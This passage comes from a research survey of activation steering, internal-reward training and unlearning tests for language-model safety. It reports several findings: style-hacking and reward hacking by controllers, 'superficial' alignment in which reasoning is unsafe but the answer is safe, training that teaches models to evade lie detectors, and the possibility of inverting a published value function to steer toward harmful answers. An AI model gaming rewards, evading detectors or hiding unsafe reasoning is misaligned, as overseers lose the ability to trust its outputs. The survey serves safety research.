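where $z_t$ is the hidden representation at layer 20. Suppose the probabilities at four successive points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The margins are 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. A value function that looks only at the end of the answer would learn 0.1 and treat it as safe, while this one learns −0.3.

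The value function is again a small network trained with a Bellman equation, except that each state's value is the smaller of its own margin and the next state's value, instead of an average. In practice, a discount factor softens this slightly. If the predicted value is above a threshold, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it tries adding random vectors of limited length to the hidden state and keeps the one that gives the highest predicted value. Later layers process the result, so this edit affects more of the model's computation than an edit to the last layer would.

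Karnik and Bansal tested five models on prompts that had led to offensive answers without steering. They also trained a simpler version of the value function using only the classifier's output at the end of the answer. Coherence is the similarity between the prompt and the answer, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Safe with RE-Control | Safe with final verdict only | Safe with worst case | Coherence, RE-Control | Coherence, worst case |
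|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama2-7b | 48% | 71% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 67% | 69% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 17% | 29% | 54% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 61% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

BRT-Align clearly outperformed RE-Control, but considering the worst case explains little of the difference except on Falcon-7B. RE-Control was also handicapped by its value function, which detected almost none of the unsafe answers in a separate test on Llama2-7b and so gave it little guidance for steering.

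The same classifier trained the controller and judged which answers were safe, and some answers passed because steering made them strange. One prompt began "Regardless of your current feelings, how would", and the original model continued it with a description of child rape. The steered model asked how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is less offensive but makes no sense. The loss of coherence is harder to judge, because a good reply to an offensive prompt may well resemble the prompt less. Some steered answers were real improvements. When a patient in one prompt asked which knife to use to stab himself, the original model recommended one, while the steered model asked why he wanted to do it.

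Karnik and Bansal call their controller "least restrictive" because it leaves safe answers alone. On Llama2-7b, the value function flagged 98 percent of unsafe answers but also 25 percent of safe ones. On one of the test sets, about 14 percent of this model's answers were unsafe. At that rate, the value function would correctly flag about 139 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 215, so most of the answers the controller interfered with would have been harmless. A developer who wanted to avoid interfering with harmless answers to chemistry students would need a much lower rate of false alarms.

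Karnik and Bansal report that their value function predicted harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance, on average. The hidden states evidently contain information about whether an answer will become harmful before the harmful text appears.

### Measuring the size of an edit

RE-Control limits its edits by their length. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, argue that length is the wrong measure, because two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the model's output. They would rather limit the KL divergence between the steered and the original model, as RLHF does. Computing this for whole answers is difficult, so they use an approximation that holds for small edits:

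$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F u, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\,W$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ the original probabilities of the next token. The expression $u^\top F u$ is the variance, under those probabilities, of the changes that $u$ makes to the tokens' scores. If an edit raises all the scores equally, the variance is zero and the edit costs nothing, which is right because the probabilities stay the same.

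Their method, MISVO, has no controller that carries over from one prompt to the next. For each prompt it learns a separate vector for every position in the answer, starting from zero. It samples a group of answers, scores them, and updates each vector by

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\,(g_t - \lambda F_t u_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_t$ pushes up the tokens found in above-average answers and pushes down those in below-average ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with vectors in place of weights. It needs between 256 and 1,024 sampled answers for every prompt, which is far too expensive for most chatbots.

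In the toy model, the penalty changes which number the controller edits. The approximation gives a penalty of about 1.31 for raising $h_1$ by 1 and about 0.11 for lowering $h_2$ by 1, although the two edits have the same length. Under the exact KL penalty with $\beta = 0.2$, the best edit leaves $h_1$ unchanged and subtracts 5 from $h_2$. For a pair that reacts, this edit sets $h_2$ to 0 and gives the same probabilities as the optimal policy in the earlier example.

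The best edit for a pair that doesn't react also subtracts 5, so $h_2$ becomes 0 for pairs that react and −5 for pairs that don't, and a probe can still distinguish them. The penalty makes the edit more precise but doesn't remove the fact from the edited state.

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on general preferences and on programming, not on harmful requests. On 100 prompts with a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, they compared the best answer that each method found in the same number of samples:

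| Method | Reward | Length of the edit | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without steering | 8.89 | – | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Steering with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 48 |

MISVO earned more reward than steering without a penalty and drifted less than a third as far. The comparison with the penalty on length is less informative because, at the chosen setting, that penalty allowed almost no change. MISVO's drift is "minimal" only by comparison. It is almost a thousand times the KL of about 0.05 in Zaradoukas and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

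Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the highest mean reward in six of the seven combinations of model and task they tested, including one tie with sampling without steering. On general preferences, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so the researchers can't rule out that some of the gain came from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### Choosing one readable feature per token

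Raw vectors like these are hard to interpret. The developer could see that the controller had changed a state, but not whether it had blocked a reaction mechanism or added an apology. Sparse autoencoders can help, since many of their features have readable labels.

In Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL), a controller picks one SAE feature to amplify at every token. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, attach a small policy network to one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google. The network reads the activation $x_t$ and picks a feature $i$ from about 16,000. The edited activation is

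$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + c\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $c$ a fixed strength. To stop the policy from settling on a few favourites too early, they let it choose only from a small starting set and the features that have already been active in the same answer. After each run they have a log of which feature the policy amplified at which token.

They trained the policy with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. For the safety task, the reward was 1 if the model refused a harmful request and 0 if it complied. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the refusal rate rose from 41.5 to 49.1 percent. They also tried simpler rules for choosing the feature, and also tested these on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in answers to ambiguous questions.

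| Feature amplified | HarmBench, refusals | BBQ, unbiased answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 60.2% |
| Random | 45.4% | 58.4% |
| Random, from the restricted set | 47.0% | 60.2% |
| Most active | 48.0% | 59.9% |
| Chosen by the trained policy | 49.1% | 65.9% |

The trained policy gained 7.7 points on HarmBench. Always amplifying the most active feature, which involves no learning, gained 6.6 points, and steering with random features gained about half as much as the policy. The policy's 1.1-point lead over amplifying the most active feature is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 between its training runs, so there is little evidence that reinforcement learning found features that matter for refusing. More likely, almost any steering of this strength makes the model somewhat less likely to comply. The total gain is also uncertain, because the score without steering had a standard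 deviation of 9.1 between runs.

On BBQ, by contrast, the simple rules had no effect and the trained policy gained 5.7 points. A controller can therefore learn from a reward to choose useful features, but the safety result is not an example of this.

Cho and colleagues also cut off the answers on HarmBench after 32 tokens, so a model that began with an apology and then gave the harmful instructions could have counted as refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose only from 0.7 to 6.1 percent. Steering several layers of Gemma at once brought its refusal rate to 87 percent, but with that many layers steered, no single feature explains the result.

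Cho and colleagues also conclude that the effect of amplifying a feature can differ from what its label in the log suggests. In mathematics problems, amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" corrected calculations of speed, while amplifying "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic. It would therefore be risky for the chemistry developer to read the log as a list of the knowledge that the controller had blocked. The policy also can't turn features down, so it can add a push toward refusing but can't directly suppress a feature that carries a hazardous fact.

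### What a preference loss does to readable features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built a controller that can turn features both up and down. Their method is called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). A single-layer network reads the activation $x$ at layer 12 and computes a number for every SAE feature:

$$v = \text{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \tau,\, 0), \qquad a = W_a x + b_a$$

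A positive entry of $v$ amplifies a feature, a negative one suppresses it, and any $a$ between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ leaves it unchanged. The SAE decodes $v$ into a vector, which the controller adds to the activation. In the final version, the controller changed about 95 features per token in Gemma-2-2B and 58 in Gemma-2-9B.

Despite the name, FSRL does not learn from rewards on sampled answers. It minimises SimPO, a loss on pairs of existing answers:

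$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ gives an average per token. The loss is low when the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a margin that depends on $\gamma$. The model generates no text during training, so FSRL lacks the online sampling that seemed to protect other abilities in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. It also lacks a KL penalty, the usual limit on drift.

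Ferrao and colleagues mainly wanted to see what preference training changes. They used another language model to sort the features by their labels. One group, which they call alignment features, covers concepts such as ethics, honesty and safety. The other covers style, including punctuation, lists and code formatting. In the 2B model, the controller reduced the alignment features' share of all active features from 23 to 13 percent and raised the style features' share from 19 to 50 percent. In the 9B model, the alignment share fell from 19 to 9 percent and the style share rose from 12 to 42 percent.

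They then switched off the controller's edits to one group at a time and measured how much the preference loss rose.

| Edits switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Without a controller, the loss was 6.99 for the 2B model and 6.09 for the 9B model, so in the smaller model most of the improvement depended on style. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and between 5 and 6 times as much in the 9B model. Some features were sorted wrongly, but even if those had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the controller lowers the loss by changing presentation instead of content.

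The result for alignment features is harder to interpret than the finding about style, because the group includes deception, violence and dangerous content as well as honesty and refusals. A smaller share could mean that the controller suppressed honesty, or that it suppressed features for harmful text, which would be an improvement.

To test whether the controller needed to edit style features, the researchers trained new versions that could not edit them. GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last column shows the share of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's.

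| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Open-ended answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 55.8 | 53.5 | 8.5% |
| 2B, FSRL | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0% |
| 2B, FSRL without style features | 60.1 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| 9B, original | 61.0 | 75.7 | 34.7% |
| 9B, FSRL | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2% |
| 9B, FSRL without style features | 62.8 | 18.6 | 5.6% |

The standard controller achieved its low loss by badly damaging the model. When asked about actors who started on Broadway, one steered model wrote an answer that began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers", with almost no spaces, and soon broke down into invented names. Removing the style features helped the 9B model somewhat but made the 2B model's mathematics worse. Style edits therefore caused some of the damage, but most of it remained without them.

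Steering does not have to do this much harm. An earlier version of the 2B controller reached almost the same loss, 2.60, and kept 44 percent on GSM8K. It used a different SAE, changed 360 features per token instead of 95, and allowed features to become negative, unlike the final version. Making fewer edits may have made the controller easier to study but much more destructive, although the cause is hard to identify because so many details changed at once.

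These results suggest that training on a reward won't necessarily find the right internal target. The preference data contained no instruction to change punctuation, and the loss alone did not show that the model had stopped writing usable text. A safety classifier might have similar weaknesses. If it scores text as more dangerous when it contains numbered steps and precise quantities, for example, a controller might learn to suppress the format of a recipe and leave the chemistry intact. The developer could check for this by switching off groups of features, as Ferrao and colleagues did.

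### What remains when the controller is gone

Of the experiments described so far, these come closest to the chemistry developer's situation, because none of the controllers needs a list of facts to remove. BRT-Align needs a classifier and a broad collection of prompts, RE-Control needs a reward model, and MISVO works with any function that scores answers. The other methods require somewhat more: Pref-CTRL and FSRL learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and CRL's safety reward requires a set of harmful requests.

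However, these methods do not work as unlearning because they leave the original weights unchanged, and anyone with those weights can run the model without the controller. Entesari and colleagues note that their steered model is identical to the original when the vectors are zero. Ferrao and colleagues present the frozen model's intact abilities as an advantage, which they are for their purpose, but not for a developer who wants to publish a model's weights.

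A controller is more useful when the developer runs the model on its own servers and users see only the answers, because users can't switch the controller off. It can still only suppress dangerous knowledge, not remove it, and an unusual prompt might lead to a hidden state that the value function misjudges. None of these experiments tested whether a particular fact had become harder to recover.

The knowledge also remains inside the model while the controller is running. RE-Control and MISVO edit the state just before the output, so they leave all the earlier layers unchanged. BRT-Align and FSRL edit earlier layers and may disrupt how later layers use a fact, but given the same text, a probe on any layer before the edit would find the same information as in the original model.

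A developer could make a fixed vector permanent by adding it to the model's biases, but the edits of these controllers are harder to make permanent. Ferrao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an FSRL edit is equivalent to a small change in the weights of the next computation. But the change depends on the input, so no single set of new weights reproduces it. The developer could instead train the model to imitate its own steered answers, but that would again be training on text, which does not specifically train it to erase the underlying knowledge.

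Publishing a controller could even make harmful answers easier to produce. For any hidden state, the gradient of RE-Control's value function gives the direction that leads to higher-scoring answers. Someone with the model and the value function could steer in the opposite direction, towards the answers the developer wanted to prevent.

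## Experiments that take the reward from hidden states

RE-Control predicts a reward from a model's hidden states, then edits those states while the model runs. Other methods also take a reward from hidden states but use it to train the model's weights, so there is no separate controller that someone with the weights could leave out.

### What an internal reward can reach

A reward based only on answers can miss unsafe reasoning. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, might work through a hazardous synthesis and then refuse to answer. A judge that reads only the refusal would give it full marks, while the hidden state at the end of the reasoning might still indicate that the reasoning was unsafe. A judge could read the reasoning too, but hidden states may contain information that the model doesn't put into words. *Right Makes Might* (2026), which rewards correct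 answers for having similar hidden states, cites a finding that a simple linear probe can predict a reward almost as well as a full reward model.

An internal reward can also keep training going once every answer passes the safety classifier. Suppose the chemistry developer's model writes four refusals to one question. The classifier scores each refusal 1, so every advantage is zero. A probe on the hidden states scores the safety of the four reasoning traces at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If these scores are the reward, GRPO's advantages are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, and training discourages the fourth line of reasoning.

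With GRPO, such a reward would not also favour erasing a fact over disconnecting it. In the earlier toy model, disconnection leaves $h_2$ at 5 for chemicals that react, while erasure sets it to 0. If the developer subtracts $0.1\,h_2$ from the reward, the disconnected model loses 0.5 on every answer about these chemicals and the erased model loses nothing. But $h_2$ depends only on the question, so all the answers in a GRPO group lose the same 0.5, and subtracting the group's average cancels it.

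The general reason is that when a reward $R_\theta$ depends on the model's own hidden states, the gradient of its expected value has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)]$$

The first term changes how often the model writes each text, and the second changes the model's hidden states for a given text. Ordinary GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, so it uses only the first term. To change the hidden states directly, the developer would have to differentiate the probe's score through the model's activations, much as RMU does with its loss.

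### CRAFT's regions of safe and unsafe reasoning

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, introduced CRAFT to prevent what they call superficial safety alignment, in which a model reasons unsafely but gives a safe answer. (This is a separate paper from *RL Forgets!*, whose first two authors have the same surnames.)

CRAFT first learns where different kinds of reasoning lie in the model's hidden space. It takes the hidden state of the last reasoning token and projects it to a unit vector $z$. Each training example is labelled safe, unsafe, or "rethink", which means the reasoning is not clearly harmful but needs reconsideration. The model evaluates its own reasoning to produce these labels, and the safety classifier Llama-Guard then checks them. The 2,500 harmful training prompts were deliberately selected, so CRAFT uses more supervision than a general judge of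 outputs would, although it doesn't use a list of hazardous facts.

The first stage uses contrastive learning, which moves similar examples together and different ones apart. One loss gives each class its own region around a centre $\mu$. Another keeps $z$ stable when a program paraphrases the reasoning or drops some tokens. A third trains a safety head, a small network that maps $z$ to a score $p_z$ near 0 for unsafe reasoning, 0.5 for rethink and 1 for safe.

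Luo and colleagues describe rethink as a transitional region between safe and unsafe. Its centre falls between the other two when projected onto the line joining them, but in Qwen3-4B-Thinking it is 64 units from the safe centre and 54 from the unsafe one, while those two are only 42 units apart. Rethink traces in that model therefore differ from the others mostly in directions other than the one from safe to unsafe.

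The second stage is GRPO with three rewards. If $p_y$ is a text evaluator's probability that the answer is safe, they are

$$R_{\text{position}} = \alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - \beta\cos(z,\mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\text{rethink}})$$

$$R_{\text{text}} = 2p_y - 1, \qquad R_{\text{consistency}} = 1 - |p_z - p_y|$$

and the total is their weighted sum. A refusal with $p_y = 0.95$ after reasoning with $p_z = 0.2$ earns 0.9 for its text but only 0.25 for consistency. The consistency reward is no use alone, because a harmful answer that follows equally harmful reasoning would earn close to 1.

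### How well CRAFT works

Luo and colleagues tested CRAFT on two reasoning models. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and the StrongReject benchmark, which they ran with and without two kinds of attack. GPT-4o judged how much of the reasoning was harmful, and the StrongReject scorer rated the answers. Lower scores are better. IPO, the strongest competitor, replaces unsafe reasoning steps with safe ones and learns from the resulting pairs.

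| Model and method | JailbreakBench, reasoning | JailbreakBench, answers | StrongReject, reasoning | StrongReject, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.495 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, IPO | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CRAFT | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 0.687 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.429 |
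| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, IPO | 0.197 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, CRAFT | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.063 |

The reported improvements of 82.1 percent in reasoning safety and 89.6 percent in answer safety are average relative reductions in harmfulness scores compared with the original models. The lead over IPO is much smaller.

The StrongReject scorer also supplied the text reward, so the answer scores could partly reflect training on the same measure used in the test. To check this, Luo and colleagues rescored JailbreakBench with Llama-Guard and found similar gains. They call Llama-Guard an independent evaluator, although they had also used it to check the labels behind CRAFT's regions. GPT-4o's judgments of the reasoning are better evidence, since GPT-4o was not used in training.

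Surprisingly, CRAFT also raised the average score on mathematics and programming by 8 percent, which Luo and colleagues attribute to practice in reasoning. They added harmless prompts to the training data because training only on harmful ones made the models refuse too much, but they don't report how often the final models refuse harmless requests.

Removing parts of the method from Qwen gives the most relevant comparison for the chemistry developer, because one version used only the text reward.

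| Version | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.524 |
| Text reward only | 0.423 |
| Without the consistency reward | 0.371 |
| Without the position reward | 0.353 |
| Without the text reward | 0.279 |
| Full CRAFT | 0.099 |

The internal rewards account for most of the improvement. The version without a text reward beat the version with only a text reward, although the former's consistency reward still used the text evaluator. However, the version with only a text reward was trained directly on the StrongReject scorer, and its score on that benchmark fell only from 0.429 to 0.312, which is a weak result for reinforcement learning on the test's own measure. Luo and colleagues mention a limited training budget, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

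None of these tests measured whether the models had lost any knowledge. In a smaller Qwen model, safe and unsafe reasoning formed more clearly separated clusters after CRAFT than before. As with ASRU's clusters, this separation is useful for refusing but doesn't suggest that knowledge was erased.

### The theorem on superficial alignment

Luo and colleagues claim that their consistency reward eliminates superficially aligned policies. Their formal result is that at any local optimum of the total reward,

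$$\mathbb{E}\,|p_z - p_y| \le C\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of a small shift in the hidden state and $C$ depends on how sharply the projection and the safety head can respond to it. The proof starts by supposing that the mismatch is larger. It assumes that a slightly different policy exists whose final hidden state differs by up to $\varepsilon$ but whose outputs have the same probabilities. A shift of this kind could bring $p_z$ closer to $p_y$ and raise the consistency reward at no cost to the text reward, so the policy was not at an optimum after all.

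This argument works only if the shift moves $p_z$ in the right direction, but its continuity assumption only limits how far $p_z$ can move. Where the safety head is flat, a small shift doesn't change $p_z$. The proof also doesn't rule out the shift lowering the position reward by as much as it raises the consistency reward.

A more serious problem is the assumption that GRPO reaches a local optimum of the total reward. A shift that leaves all output probabilities unchanged affects only the second term of the gradient above, which ordinary GRPO omits. Training could therefore stop without making the improvement used in the proof.

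Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only that two scores agree, which is weaker than the claim. The policy's output includes its reasoning, so the shift in the proof changes the safety head's score without changing what the model writes. The two scores could therefore agree while the model writes the same unsafe reasoning as before. The evidence that CRAFT makes reasoning safer comes from the experiments, where superficial alignment became much rarer but did not disappear.

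### A penalty for search agents

CRAFT trains on harmful requests, but a simpler internal reward partly worked with harmless training questions. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search engine, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. Training made the models better at finding answers but also more willing to search for harmful material. The models still refused most harmful requests, but if a short prompt made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their searches was up to 68.6 percent lower than before search training.

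To find out why, Yang and colleagues looked at the hidden state at the marker that opens a search query. For Qwen, they took the average state on harmful requests with the prompt that triggers a search, and subtracted the average on the same requests without that prompt. For Llama, they contrasted harmful and harmless requests. Each contrast gives a direction $d$ in activation space. After 200 steps of search training, the models' states projected about 2.5 times as far along $d$ as before.

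Steering the original Qwen along this direction raised the safety of its searches from 36 to 65 on a 100-point scale, so the direction influences what the model searches for. However, $d$ is defined to point toward harmful searches, and adding it made searches safer. Yang and colleagues probably reversed the sign in either the definition or the steering.

They then repeated the search training with a penalty:

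$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\, \hat h \cdot \hat d)$$

where $\hat h$ and $\hat d$ are the hidden state and the direction, both scaled to length 1. The hidden state comes from a frozen copy of the model as it was before search training. The program cuts the text off at the marker, so the penalty depends on the question and the reasoning before the query, not on the query's own words.

Only about one in ten of the harmless training queries fell on the harmful side, with an average projection of 0.04. At $\lambda = 16$, the penalty for such a query was about 0.64, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. By step 50 of Qwen's training, the share of queries that triggered the penalty had fallen below 1 percent. Computation increased by 0.3 percent.

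Yang and colleagues report that the penalty restored safety to its level before search training, with little loss of accuracy, but that level was low. Under the same trigger, Qwen's searches scored 39.7 out of 100 with the penalty and 37.0 before search training. Llama's scored 24.8 and 22.5. In the steering test, only 78 of the original Qwen's 267 queries had counted as safe.

As a control, they replaced $d$ with a random direction, which gave no protection. They conclude that the specific direction matters, not just the presence of a penalty. But none of the 30,016 training queries had a positive projection on the random direction, so the penalty never applied and the control was just a second run without one. A fairer control would have penalised a similar number of queries chosen for an unrelated reason.

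Training can go wrong without a task reward. In another variation, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen only on harmful requests and only with the penalty, and it either stopped searching or searched for the word "query".

### Probes that grade corrections

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of internal rewards, but it concerns factual errors rather than unlearning. It aimed to make Gemma-3-12B-IT produce fewer false claims and correct those it made. This is in a sense the opposite of unlearning, because the goal is for the model to use knowledge it already has.

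The experiments began with an expensive judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which checked about five million names, dates and other claims in Gemma's long answers and found 23 percent of them unsupported. Gemma then maintained, retracted or corrected each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error.

Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. One finds claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two grade retractions and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward. The reward for a correction ranges from 0.1 to 0.95, depending on the probe's estimate of how likely the correction is to be right, and the reward for a retraction is at most about 0.62. Vague responses receive no reward, and unreadable ones receive a penalty of 0.2.

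After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. The total has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Share of original false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in an answer improve the rest of it | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims | 13% |

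Only the first part is in the weights alone. The others need the probes to run while the model writes, and the best result also needs 32 attempts at each correction. Much of the second part doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Goodfire's web article about the study, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections already gave a 25 percent reduction.

The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, about 63, so it had not simply become vaguer. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the reward with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

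Because the reward rules give no credit for standing by a claim, training had the unintended effect of teaching the model to back down whenever it was challenged. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it 38 percent of the time, and the trained model almost never did. Each answer had only about one such false alarm, compared with more than five correct detections, and the 58 percent figure already includes the harm from these errors.

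The study also provides good evidence that hidden states can contain information that a model's own judgements don't express. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write up to 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose the best one either by probe score or by Gemma's own written ratings. Choosing by probe score gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher. Goodfire suggests that the mechanism for checking facts may be poorly "wired up" to the output, which would make the internal signal partly disconnected, like $h_2$ in the toy model.

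### Training against a detector

The main objection to all these methods is that a model trained against a detector may learn to satisfy the detector without changing the behaviour it was meant to measure. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training against a lie detector can make a model either honest or able to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate detector, a stronger KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and less exploration during training. The last condition is a problem for GRPO because it learns by exploring.

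Prasad and colleagues reply that they run their probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. Their results support this, because the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. The researchers accept that much longer training might make the probes unreliable.

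For unlearning, however, a frozen copy can't distinguish a fact the trained model has erased from one it still stores but has disconnected, because the copy reads only the model's text, whatever happens inside the copy. The same is true of the penalty for search agents. A frozen copy may still judge text better than an ordinary classifier does.

Another approach is to keep using the model's current activations and update the detector during training. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) takes a safety score from every layer of the model and updates the scorer after each batch. The scores determine how much DPO relies on each pair of answers. For Llama2-7B, the average rate of toxic answers fell to 21.4 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for ordinary DPO. Sampling new answers throughout training lowered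 the rate to 17.1 percent but took over 300 times as much computation.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested whether detectors still work after this kind of training. One experiment used a probe on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to choose the better and worse answers for DPO. The share of toxic answers fell from 23 to 14 percent, and a new probe trained afterwards still detected toxic answers with an AUC of 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When a text classifier was used instead, the share of toxic answers fell to 11 percent, but the new probe's AUC was only 0.77.

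Wehner and Fritz count the higher AUC as a success because they want to keep monitoring the model. A developer who wants to erase something would want a lower AUC. By that standard the ordinary text classifier did better, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Their other experiment is the only one here that clearly uses the second term of the gradient. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, so that training penalized the activations directly. Toxicity rose to 35 percent, compared with 38 percent without the penalty. The AUC of the probes used in training fell slightly, from 0.97 to about 0.95, but new probes still reached at least 0.96, so toxicity was as easy to read from the activations as before.

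## Tests of whether the knowledge is gone

Suppose the chemistry developer has trained a model on the safety classifier's score, and the model has stopped giving dangerous answers. To find out whether the knowledge is gone, the developer has to try to recover it. If a test recovers a fact that it did not supply, the fact must still have been stored in the model. If the test recovers nothing, either the fact is gone or the test was too weak. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* describes a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure of unlearning for safety.

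### Asking in other ways

The easiest test is to reword the questions. *TULIP* (2026) did this with TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and the forgetting scores of NPO and SimNPO dropped sharply. TULIP's own method remained effective, which the paper attributes to editing the hidden states in which the forgotten answer becomes readable.

Yes-or-no questions, such as those in HFRU's tests, check whether a model still recognises a name it no longer produces. A fair test includes some questions whose correct answer is "no".

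Membership inference tests whether a model's outputs still show that it was trained on a text, usually by measuring how predictable the text is to the model. Zaradoukas and colleagues ran the RWKU version of this test on PURGE, where a higher score on texts about the person the model is meant to forget indicates more forgetting. They describe the result as effective unlearning, but the score rose only from 40.04 to 40.26, which indicates almost no forgetting. NPO scored 44.75, though it has an advantage in this comparison because it trains directly on such texts.

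Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits is another simple test. Rounding adds no information, so any fact that returns must have been in the weights all along. After rounding to 8 bits, TULIP had the best forgetting score of the methods compared, but it did less well at 4 bits, probably because its changes to the weights were too localised to survive coarse rounding.

### Reading the activations

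A probe can learn facts from its own training labels, so researchers have to test it on facts left out of its training. The logit lens avoids this problem because it needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which tokens already score highest there. However, it finds only information stored in a form that the output matrix can decode.

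*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used the logit lens on two variants of representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. The test revealed forgotten knowledge in the middle layers of one variant, but in no layer of the other. Further training on a few samples of the forgotten material, or material close to it, brought the knowledge back in full. The variant that passed the logit lens test was more robust to this training, but passing did not mean that the knowledge was gone.

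Editing the activations is a more active test. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, one such edit raised an RMU-treated model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7 percent, about the same as the 64.4 percent it scored before unlearning. The edit changed no weights and taught the model no biology, so the knowledge must have survived. This also weakens the earlier evidence from linear probes, which found almost nothing in models treated with CUT, RMU's predecessor. RMU and CUT differ, but a probe's failure to find knowledge is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

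### Reasoning traces

In reasoning models, the written working offers another place to look. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two such models and tested them on WMDP. They had another model, o3-mini, sort each reasoning trace into one of four categories:

- irrelevant content
- facts or inferences relevant to the question
- correct elimination of a wrong option
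- support for the correct answer

They counted all but the first as leaks.

They also developed R²MU, a variant of RMU for reasoning models. It splits each hazardous text into segments, has the model reason about each one, and pushes the representations of this reasoning toward a random point, as RMU does with the text itself. A further loss term keeps the representations of mathematical reasoning close to those of the original model. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average score on three reasoning benchmarks.

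| Model and method | Traces that leak | Correct final answers | Reasoning ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
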